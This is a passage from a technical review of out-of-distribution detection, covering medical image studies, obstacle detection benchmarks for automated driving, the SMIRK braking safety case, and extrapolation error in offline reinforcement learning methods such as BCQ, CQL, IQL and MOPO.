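The histogram method's success reflects the design of the tests more than an ability to recognize disease. Shuffling all the voxels in a scan would destroy the anatomy but leave the histogram unchanged. When histograms separate two datasets perfectly, brightness alone is enough to tell them apart, so a neural network that also separates them may have learned nothing about the tumor. Vasiliuk and colleagues therefore recommend using simple methods to check benchmarks for such shortcuts. Another of their baselines, which uses only the total volume that the network outlines, missed 60% of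 OOD scans on the MRI tests, fewer than the ensemble did.

Synthetic anomalies, such as random patches of noise, have been criticized because no medical imaging process produces them. The MOOD method trains on similar artificial anomalies and missed only 11% of CT scans with added noise.

*Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) reports that the histogram method came second in one track of the 2022 challenge. In that paper's CT tests, its reproduction of the winning entry had an AUROC of only 56%. Vasiliuk and colleagues' later reimplementation of the winning entry did much better, with the lowest average miss rate on CT of all the methods they tried, so the poor result may be partly due to how the method was reproduced.

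### Silent failures in COVID-19 scans

González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, studied a network that outlines infected areas of the lungs. They trained it on 160 CT scans and kept 39 for testing. They call a failure silent if the outline is poor but the detector does not flag the scan. To judge an outline $A$ against an expert's outline $B$, they used the Dice score:

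$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice score measures how much the network's segmentation overlaps with the expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the network and the expert each mark 100 voxels but agree on 50, the score is 0.5. In this study, any score below 0.6 counted as poor.

The detector computes a Mahalanobis distance from features in the network's middle layers. The table compares its misses with those of the softmax score.

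| OOD scans | Missed, Mahalanobis | Missed, softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Two other public datasets (70 scans) | 4% | 84% |
| Test scans with simulated artifacts | 45% | 94% |
| Test scans stretched, rotated or shifted | 24% | 89% |
| Another hospital, COVID-19 (50 scans) | 14% | 42% |
| Another hospital, mostly other lung conditions (50 scans) | 18% | 62% |
| Spleen scans | 7% | 85% |
| Colon scans | 0% | 81% |

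On the two public datasets, the Mahalanobis detector flagged every scan that the network outlined badly, but also many that it outlined well. At the other hospital, the detector flagged 86% of COVID-19 scans and 82% of scans in the other group, so it was probably responding more to the hospital's equipment or patients than to the disease. It also failed to flag some in-distribution scans that the network outlined badly because the infected areas were small or unusual.

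The false-alarm rate was higher than intended. González and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the training scans, but their error figures imply that the detector flagged about 5 of the 39 ID test scans, or 13%. The true rate is uncertain with so few scans, but such an excess is expected when engineers calibrate a detector on its own training data.

The choice of layer had a large effect. On the public datasets, AUROC was 96% with features from the middle of the network, 81% with features from the first block and 50% with features from the last block. In OpenMIBOOD, by contrast, early layers seem to have helped the multi-layer detector.

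### Rare skin conditions

A test of unseen diseases is more informative if familiar and unfamiliar cases come from the same clinics. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 most common skin conditions as ID and 199 rarer ones as OOD. The test set had 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 cases of 65 rare conditions that did not appear in training.

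They did train on 68 other rare conditions. Their method gives each of these its own class, even if it has only one or two examples, and minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{fine}} + \lambda L_{\text{coarse}}.$$

The fine loss penalizes the network for predicting the wrong condition, and the coarse loss penalizes it for confusing common conditions with rare ones. The novelty score is the total probability the network assigns to the rare classes. A new rare condition can get a high score even if it does not match any one rare class, because the network may spread a high total probability across several of them.

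| Method | AUROC for rare conditions | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One added class | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| One class per rare training condition | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| The same with the coarse loss, $\lambda=0.1$ | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 83.0% | 76.3% |

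Guha Roy and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score did worse than the softmax score, the reverse of the OpenMIBOOD result. They attribute this to the small number of examples for some conditions. Another likely reason is that the rare cases came from the same sites and cameras as the common ones, so there was no change of equipment to detect.

Training on more rare conditions improved detection of rare conditions that were not in the training set. AUROC rose from 73.1% with 17 rare training conditions to 79.4% with all 68, and showed no sign of leveling off. The coarse loss needed a low weight, because at $\lambda=1$ AUROC fell to 71.3% and accuracy to 50.5%.

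Even the ensemble had an FPR95 of 61.4%. Guha Roy and colleagues do not specify which class is positive, so this is either the share of rare cases missed or the share of common cases wrongly flagged. Either would be a serious limitation in a clinic.

Dermatologists rated the danger of each rare condition if left untreated. AUROC was 89.2% for high-risk conditions, 81.4% for medium-risk and 83.3% for low-risk, but the high-risk group had only 64 cases. Results by skin type are even less certain, because the group with the darkest skin had only 28 common and 18 rare cases.

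### Artifacts and wrong diagnoses

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested whether detectors that find artifacts also find wrong diagnoses. They trained networks on skin images and breast ultrasound images without artifacts, then tested 16 detectors on 250 skin images with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with written annotations. The table gives AUROC for two detectors on a ResNet-18.

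| Detector | Skin: artifact | Skin: wrong diagnosis | Breast: artifact | Breast: wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 49.3% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.9% | 62.1% | 77.1% | 52.7% |

The Mahalanobis score was much better at finding artifacts. The softmax score was better at finding wrong diagnoses, though only slightly on the skin images.

Anthony and Kamnitsas replaced each artifact with a patch from elsewhere in the same image to see how the artifacts affected the networks. Some diagnoses changed, and an artifact could make a network more confident. Some diagnoses were correct only when the artifact was present. Counting these diagnoses as successes makes a detector look more reliable than it is, because they would become errors if the link between artifact and disease changed.

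Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score. When they removed the images that the Mahalanobis score flagged and then those that the softmax score flagged, diagnoses on the remaining images were more accurate and fewer of those images contained artifacts. Using both scores also rejected more images. If each detector accepted 75% of ordinary images and their decisions were independent, only 56% would pass both.

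Detection also depends on what the artifact looks like. Anthony and colleagues labeled the colors of artifacts in 11,355 images and tested 40 detectors. With a network that classifies skin lesions, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like a lesion. Most detectors did worse when an artifact's color differed from that of the region the network uses for its diagnosis. To check that color was responsible, the researchers also recolored artifacts in the same images.

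Their explanation is that color changes move the features mainly along directions in which the training data vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to those directions. Removing such directions from the features reduced the problem for several detectors, but finding them required examples of the artifacts.

### From stored images to patients

All these studies tested detectors on stored images. None showed the detectors' warnings to clinicians during care or measured patient outcomes, so they do not show that a detector makes diagnosis safer. Anthony and colleagues note that recent US and EU regulatory guidance highlights the need for machine-learning systems to handle OOD inputs, but good benchmark results do not show that a system does this in a hospital.

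The harm from a false alarm depends on how the hospital uses the network. If a radiologist examines every scan anyway, the radiologist only loses the network's help on that scan. If the network is meant to replace some of the radiologist's work, each false alarm adds a scan to the radiologist's list and may delay a patient's result.

If a hospital processed 1,000 chest scans, 20 of them from an unfamiliar source, a detector with the COVID-19 study's 13% false-alarm rate and 4% miss rate would catch about 19 of the 20 but raise about 127 false alarms. Checking those false alarms would take a radiologist about 21 hours at ten minutes each.

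A miss can be more harmful, because the patient's doctor may rely on a wrong result. González and colleagues warn that a poor outline can misrepresent how far an infection has spread, and that inexperienced radiologists may not notice the mistake.

Guha Roy and colleagues quantified this trade-off by assigning a penalty of 1 to every wrong diagnosis and 0.5 to every unnecessary refusal to diagnose a common condition. A dermatologist reviewed these values. By this measure, their ensemble did best when it detected 92% of rare cases.

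That result depends on the share of rare cases, which was 44% in the test set. At the ensemble's 76.3% accuracy on common conditions, diagnosing every case in that set would give an average penalty of 0.57, and refusing every case would give 0.28. In the clinics' data as a whole, about 20% of cases were rare, and the two policies would have almost the same average penalty, 0.39 and 0.40. The best threshold in practice would therefore probably flag fewer cases than the best one on the test set. The penalties also treat a missed life-threatening condition the same as a missed harmless one, so a hospital would need to set its own penalties before choosing a threshold.

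## Studies in automated driving

A moving car has only seconds to respond to a flagged object, whereas a radiologist can take a second look at a flagged scan. The car can slow down, stop or call a remote operator. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 meters for every second the operator takes to answer. To choose well, the car's software must determine where the object is, whether it is in the way and whether it is still there in the next frame.

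A single score for the whole camera image doesn't show where an unfamiliar object is, and a small obstacle would barely affect the score. Researchers therefore usually start from a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The detector scores each pixel separately, often with the same formulas used for whole images. Neighboring flagged pixels can then be grouped into objects and followed from frame to frame.

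### Obstacle benchmarks

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) tests how well detectors find unfamiliar objects in street scenes. It builds on Cityscapes, a standard dataset for segmenting urban traffic scenes. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the benchmark has three parts. One contains real photographs of small obstacles on roads, taken from an older dataset, Lost and Found. The other two contain Cityscapes images with objects pasted in, either from a general photo collection or from the web. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) reports that the public validation sets have only 100 real and 30 altered images. The test images are hidden.

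Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, objected that pasted objects are unrealistic and that the real images show too few kinds of obstacle. They introduced two datasets of real photographs:

- **RoadAnomaly21** has 100 images with 26 types of unfamiliar object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene.
- **RoadObstacle21** has 327 images with 31 types of object on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps. Its task is to find anything on the road, familiar or not, so nobody has to decide whether a van counts as a car.

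Both benchmarks use average precision, another name for AUPR, because anomalous pixels are rare. They also report FPR95, which here is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags when it catches 95% of anomalous ones.

Large objects dominate these pixel-level metrics, so Chan and colleagues also score each object. If $G$ is the set of pixels in a real obstacle, $P$ the pixels of all flagged regions that touch it and $O$ the pixels of all other real obstacles, the overlap is

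$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|G \cup (P \setminus O)|}.$$

Suppose an obstacle covers 100 pixels, and a flagged region covers 60 of them plus 20 pixels outside. The overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. If those 20 pixels belong to a second obstacle, the formula ignores them, because flagging two obstacles as one region does not endanger the car. The overlap then rises to 60/100, or 0.6.

An obstacle counts as found if its overlap exceeds a threshold, and a flagged region counts as false if too little of it lies on real obstacles. The F1 score combines the two kinds of error:

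$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

TP is the number of obstacles found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false regions. The table gives F1 averaged over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

| Detector | Trained with outliers | Anomaly: precision | Anomaly: object F1 | Obstacle: precision | Obstacle: object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | no | 28.0% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 6.9% |
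| ODIN | no | 33.1% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 10.0% |
| Mahalanobis | no | 20.0% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 5.5% |
| Image resynthesis | no | 52.3% | 12.9% | 37.2% | 9.5% |
| SynBoost | yes | 56.4% | 11.5% | 70.3% | 40.4% |
| Maximized entropy | yes | 85.5% | 34.5% | 85.1% | 54.2% |

The detectors designed for whole images did badly. Chan and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis result partly to differences between the new scenes and Cityscapes, such as unfamiliar road surfaces. Image resynthesis generates a new picture of the street from the network's labels and compares it with the original to find differences. SynBoost combines this comparison with the network's uncertainty. Maximized entropy, a per-pixel form of outlier exposure, clearly did best.

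Even the leading detector missed 136 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 at the most lenient threshold, and it produced 151 false regions. Chan and colleagues chose each detector's pixel threshold to maximize its F1 score, which requires the correct labels, so a detector in a car, with its threshold fixed in advance, might do worse.

Its FPR95 on that dataset was 0.8%, but the dataset has about 326 ordinary road pixels for every obstacle pixel. At the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, about 73% of flagged pixels would therefore be ordinary road.

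### Progress since 2021

Newer detectors perform much better. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a method that needs no retraining and reaches an average precision of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track, compared with 52.3% and 25.9% for the best 2021 detector without outlier training. Methods trained on outliers still lead overall. The 2026 method uses CLIP, whose web training data may have included many of the objects that the benchmark treats as unfamiliar.

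On Fishyscapes, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 93.1% on the Lost and Found images and a reduction in FPR95 from 2.52% to 0.06%. The best detector that Chan and colleagues ran on the Lost and Found validation images had an average precision of 64.9%, though the two results may come from different splits of the data.

Detectors have improved less at finding whole objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an object F1 of 70.1% on RoadObstacle21, compared with 54.2% for the best 2021 detector and 69.8% for Mask2Anomaly, the method it builds on. All these recent figures come from the methods' own developers.

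Some of the progress came from fixing known weaknesses. In their review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) explain that scoring pixels separately produces many false alarms along the edges of objects, where the network's predicted labels are uncertain. Mask2Anomaly reduces these false alarms by classifying whole regions. Another method, Residual Pattern Learning, keeps outlier exposure from shifting the boundaries between known classes by training an added module on outliers and freezing the rest of the network.

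Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot be used to certify a system for real roads. They also left 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their experiments because these differed so much from the training data, although a car may meet an unfamiliar object in those conditions.

### Unfamiliar objects and difficult conditions

The BRAVO Challenge tests both problems. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe six sets of images. Two contain real photographs, one of fog, night, rain and snow and the other of unfamiliar objects. The other four contain Cityscapes images altered by adding raindrops on the lens, light flares or synthetic objects, or by replacing the road and sidewalk with strange backgrounds.

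Each entry's semantic score measures how accurately it labels known classes and whether it is less confident where it is wrong, and its OOD score measures how well it detects unfamiliar objects. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which penalizes a weakness in either. Apart from pretraining, which differed between them, the four entries in the table were trained only on Cityscapes.

| Entry | Semantic | OOD | Final |
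|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large, simple final layer | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2, largest, Mask2Former | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| PixOOD with a ResNet-101 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| PhyFea | 66.3 | 22.5 | 33.6 |

Across all submissions, the two scores were uncorrelated (R = −0.05). The second entry used Mask2Former, a more elaborate way of turning features into labels. It detected unfamiliar objects best, but its confidence was a poor guide to its own errors. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly labeled pixels, it also accepted 63.6% of wrongly labeled ones. The winning entry accepted 38.8%, which is still a large share.

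Pretraining mattered more than extra driving data. A small DINOv2 model had an OOD score of 70.6, compared with 47.6 for a model of the same size pretrained on ImageNet-1K. In a second track, where teams could train on several driving datasets, the best final score was only 62.6. Larger models did not always score higher. With the same simple final layer and image-patch size, the largest DINOv2 model had a slightly lower OOD score than the next largest.

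### Lidar and 3D detection

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. It works in the dark and can show that something solid is ahead even if a camera network has no label for it. But distant objects may return only a few points, and nearer objects hide parts of those behind them.

Li, Kang and colleagues found relatively little research on OOD detection with lidar and no dedicated benchmark, so researchers have had to make their own outliers. In 2022, Huang and colleagues tested five detectors, including the softmax and Mahalanobis scores, by inserting objects from real and simulated datasets into recorded street scans. The inserted objects need a realistic density of points, or a detector could recognize them by that alone.

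Kösel and colleagues objected in 2024 that inserted objects may reflect laser light differently from real ones and lack the natural gaps that appear where something else blocks the view. They tested their detector on real objects from nuScenes, a large driving dataset, but still trained it on artificial outliers made by resizing familiar objects.

Many 3D detection systems first draw boxes around possible objects and then score each box. If the first step draws no box around a fallen ladder, the novelty detector never scores it. A study that uses correct boxes from human labels, as one on nuScenes did, therefore does not measure this type of failure.

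Detectors must also be fast, a requirement that studies often ignore. A lidar system by Seppänen and colleagues uses an energy score with small networks to process 76 scans a second on an ordinary graphics card, which is fast enough for several scans before a car has to act.

### False alarms at ten frames a second

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible on a benchmark can be unacceptable in a car. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If the detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, a car that brakes for every alarm would brake without cause 36 times an hour, or once every 100 seconds on average.

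Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring an alarm in several consecutive frames, such as three, but this helps less when errors persist from frame to frame. A wet patch of road that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. If errors in different frames were independent, three in a row would occur only about once in 28,000 hours. If false alarms instead came in runs of ten frames, there would be 3.6 runs an hour, and the three-frame rule would remove none of them. The rule also delays the response to real obstacles by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 72 km/h travels 4 meters.

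### SMIRK: a worked safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. The system works as follows:

1. A radar detects an object and estimates the time to collision.
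2. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly, so the novelty score is the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Borg and colleagues first applied the autoencoder to the whole image. This approach looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not reject unfamiliar objects because the background dominated the score. They then applied the autoencoder to the area around the detected pedestrian instead.

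The novelty check can only prevent braking. When it raises an alarm, SMIRK leaves the decision to the driver. Borg and colleagues chose this design because the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing if it brakes for no reason. A driverless car could not use the same design, because nobody would be there to take over.

The main tests used simulated pedestrians and simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids, as the unfamiliar objects. The developers tested the system on one set of images, and a separate team then tested it on another set with different figures and shapes. The table gives results for objects within 80 meters.

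| | Developers' test, no novelty check | Developers' test, with check | Independent test, no novelty check | Independent test, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 105,588 | 105,588 | 158,066 | 158,066 |
| False detections | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The check rejected every simple shape in both tests. This brought false detections below the limit of 0.1% of images, which the pedestrian network alone had exceeded. The check also rejected some correct detections: only 20 in the developers' test, but 2,762 in the independent test, or about nine for each false detection it removed. This ratio could be different on real roads, where most objects are not pedestrians.

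All 2,762 rejected pedestrians were within 50 meters of the car, and 2,546 of the rejected images showed the same figure, a male road worker. The share of his images in which the system missed him rose from 0.1% to 3.8%. A plausible reason is that nobody in the development data wore similar clothes. If so, the autoencoder correctly identified him as unlike the development data, but the system should still have braked for him.

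Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but one result depends on which version of the requirement applies. The written version allows 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss, while the results table allows 3%. With the novelty check, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss, so SMIRK met only the limit in the table.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 standard scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 meters away. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

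The safety argument for SMIRK assumes a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. It also assumes that the driver is ready to brake. SMIRK switches off its novelty check within 10 meters because the check was unreliable there. Once the check rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object in every later frame, so one mistaken rejection can prevent braking for a real pedestrian.

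The unfamiliar objects were also limited to five simple shapes. One of them, the cylinder, appeared in the development data, and Borg and colleagues used it to help set the novelty threshold. A car on a real road could encounter a deer, a mannequin or a person in costume. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data lack this variety and say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

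### What a crash can show

A crash on a public road does not by itself show that OOD detection failed. If an automated car hits an overturned truck, the network's training data may have included no trucks on their sides, in which case a working detector might have helped. Glare may instead have caused the network to miss a truck it would normally recognize, which is an error on a known class. Or the network may have identified the truck correctly but the planning software chose the wrong response, in which case no novelty score would have helped.

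To tell these cases apart, investigators need the car's record of what it detected in each frame and its planned path. They also need to know whether a novelty detector was running and what the car was designed to do when it raised an alarm. If the car had no detector, the crash might be a reason to add one, but it is not evidence of how reliable such detectors are. If a detector raised an alarm and the car kept going, the fault lies in how the car responded to the alarm.

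## Unseen actions in offline reinforcement learning

The detectors in cars and hospitals score inputs that arrive from outside. A network that learns to choose actions can also create unfamiliar inputs by evaluating actions that are absent from its training data. This is a central problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from a fixed log of past behavior and cannot test actions as it learns. For example, a company might train driving software on recordings of human drivers because it would be dangerous to let half-trained software practice on real roads.

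Each entry in the log contains a state $s$ (such as the car's position and speed), the action $a$ that the driver took, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The program uses these entries to learn a rule for choosing actions, called a policy $\pi$, that should earn as much total reward as possible. A reward $t$ steps in the future has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The methods below assume the rewards are correct, so they do not address agents that pursue the wrong goal.

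### How extrapolation error arises

Many methods learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The log shows only the immediate reward, so Q-learning, the standard method, adds the estimated value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum covers every available action, including those absent from the log. A neural network gives an estimate for each of them, just as a classifier gives a label to any image. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the mistakes in estimates for unseen actions extrapolation error. These estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum favors those that are too high.

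Suppose a car can take one logged action, worth 1, or any of ten unseen actions, each worth 0. The network's estimate for the logged action is exact, while its estimates for the unseen actions have independent standard Gaussian errors. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. It exceeds 1 about 82% of the time, so a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate usually picks one worth 0. With only one unseen action, this would happen 16% of the time.

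The overestimate then spreads to earlier states, because their values depend on later ones. If every update adds a bias of 0.5, the total grows to

$$0.5\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 50 at a discount of 0.99. If no reward is larger than 1, the highest possible value is 100, so the error alone is half of that.

An agent that can try actions as it learns would take one whose value it overestimates, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an offline agent never gets this correction. The problem is also worse than for a classifier, because a policy favors the actions whose values the network most overestimates, while a classifier's errors don't affect which images it receives.

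### Failures on a simulated robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the force on a joint. It trains one network to estimate values and another to choose the action with the highest estimate. The task was to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using three kinds of log, each with a million steps:

- **Final buffer.** The log holds everything that one agent experienced while learning, with a lot of random noise in its actions to add variety.
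- **Concurrent.** One agent acts and learns, and a second agent learns from the same growing log but never acts.
- **Imitation.** The log comes from an agent that has already learned the task.

In all three tests, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the offline agent did much worse in every trial. Poor data cannot explain the failure with the expert's log, where the offline agent soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken and its value estimates grew without limit.

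Estimates can also be poor for actions that are in the log but rare, because training gives the most weight to the most common entries.

### Restricting actions to those like the data

Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy, BCQ, considers only actions that resemble the logged ones. It trains a generative model $G$ to produce actions like those in the log for a given state, then chooses as follows:

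1. Draw $n$ candidate actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from $G(s)$.
2. Let another network adjust each candidate by an amount $\xi_i$ of at most $\Phi$.
3. Take the adjusted action with the highest estimated value.

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i+\xi_i} Q(s,\,a_i+\xi_i), \qquad a_i \sim G(s), \quad |\xi_i| \le \Phi$$

BCQ imitates the logged actions when $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are very large. In every test, it matched or beat the agent that collected the data, including one where the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time. On the expert's log, plain imitation did better than BCQ. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that a version of BCQ for discrete actions also beat earlier algorithms on Atari games.

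BEAR, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2019, allows any action that the logged behavior $\pi_B$ might produce, even a rare one. As Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, describe it, BEAR limits the average distance between the two policies:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{MMD}(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi_B(\cdot|s))\big] \le \epsilon$$

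Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples. Both methods need a good model of the logged behavior, which is hard to learn if the log mixes many drivers with different habits.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) leaves the choice of actions free but changes the values. Its method, CQL, minimizes

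$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the log, $y$ is the usual target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next action) and $\mu$ is a distribution that favors actions with high estimates. The first term lowers the values of those actions, and the second raises the values of logged ones. If the program could set each value separately, the result would be

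$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_B(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

If drivers in some situation braked 90% of the time and swerved 10% of the time, $\mu$ gives each action 50%, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, then CQL raises the value of braking by 0.04 and lowers the value of swerving by 0.4. An action that never occurs in the log has no target to counteract the penalty, so only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values limits how far its value falls.

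With a large enough $\alpha$, CQL's estimate of a policy's value is, on average, no higher than the true value. But the penalty depends on how rare an action is, so CQL also lowers its estimates for unseen actions that would have worked well.

### Never asking about unseen actions

IQL, introduced by Kostrikov and colleagues in 2021, avoids the maximum altogether. It learns a second function, $V(s)$, from the values of logged actions only, by minimizing

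$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\big], \qquad w = \begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) > V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the logged actions. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to the higher-valued ones. If half of the logged actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, $V$ is 0.5 at $\tau=0.5$ and 0.9 at $\tau=0.9$. IQL uses $r+\gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q(s,a)$, so no update needs the value of an unseen action.

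To obtain a policy, IQL imitates the log but gives better actions more weight:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log \pi(a|s)\Big]$$

*VGAS* (2026) attributes IQL's avoidance of unseen actions to this last step. The step does not rule them out completely, because the policy is a network and may produce an action between two logged ones.

### Penalizing uncertainty

Sometimes an agent has to leave the log to do well. A penalty on uncertainty allows this if the program can predict the result with enough confidence. MOPO learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, trains the policy inside that model, and reduces each reward by an estimate $u$ of the model's error:

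$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

For example, with $\lambda=1$, a logged action with a predicted reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.9. An unseen action with a predicted reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 2.5 scores only 0.5, so the policy avoids it. If the unseen action's uncertainty is only 0.5, it scores 2.5 and the policy prefers it to the logged action.

Yu and colleagues proved that if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error, and $\lambda$ is set accordingly, a policy's penalized return in the model is at most its real return. The real return of the policy MOPO finds is then at least that of any other policy $\pi$, minus $2\lambda$ times the total uncertainty $\pi$ would encounter. Because the true error is unknown in practice, MOPO uses several networks that each predict the next state and its standard deviation, and takes the largest predicted standard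 deviation as $u$. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

MOPO still worked well in some tests. When the log showed a simulated cheetah running and the new task was to jump, the best logged episode scored 1,809 and MOPO scored 4,017. BEAR, which stays close to the log, scored 17. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, MOPO scored 2,531, while the algorithm it extends, which has no penalty, scored 14. But MOPO did poorly on some logs with little variety. On one from a partly trained walking robot, it scored 17.8 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while BRAC-v, which penalizes departures from the logged behavior, scored 81.3.

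A program can also measure uncertainty in the values themselves. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained $N$ value networks and used the lowest estimate in each update:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a')$$

The full method, SAC-N, also rewards some randomness in the policy. If the $N$ estimates follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of ten is on average $1.54\sigma$ below the mean. In the earlier example, if ten networks made independent errors about each of the ten unseen actions, the chance that at least one action's lowest estimate exceeded 1 would fall from 82% to about one in ten million. This benefit depends on the errors being independent, because if every network overestimates an action by 2, the lowest estimate is also 2 too high.

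### Do uncertainty estimates identify bad actions?

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), several of whom had also developed MOPO, argued in *COMBO* that uncertainty estimates often do not track a learned model's true error. On the jumping and angled-running tasks, a straight-line fit to MOPO's uncertainty predicted the error poorly. COMBO also trains inside a learned model, but it needs no estimate of uncertainty. Instead, it lowers the values of model-generated situations and actions, much as CQL does. The table gives average scores, or success rates for the door task, when the log came from a different task.

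| New task | Logged task | Best logged episode | CQL | MOPO | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | run | 1,809 | 741 | 4,017 | 5,309 |
| Run at an angle | run straight | 2,312 | 2,473 | 2,531 | 2,777 |
| Close a door | open a door | 100% | 36.7% | 65.8% | 98.3% |

COMBO has a clear advantage on two of the tasks, but this doesn't prove that MOPO's uncertainty estimates caused the difference, because the two methods apply different penalties. A straight-line fit is also a strict test, because a penalty could still work if it were reliably larger for worse predictions, even if the relationship were curved.

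The objection also concerns one particular estimate, the variation that each network in MOPO predicts. A network can predict little variation and still be wrong. Disagreement between networks, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in classifiers, is a different quantity. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO's developers tried only predicted variation and that later researchers tested other estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to real robots with a penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

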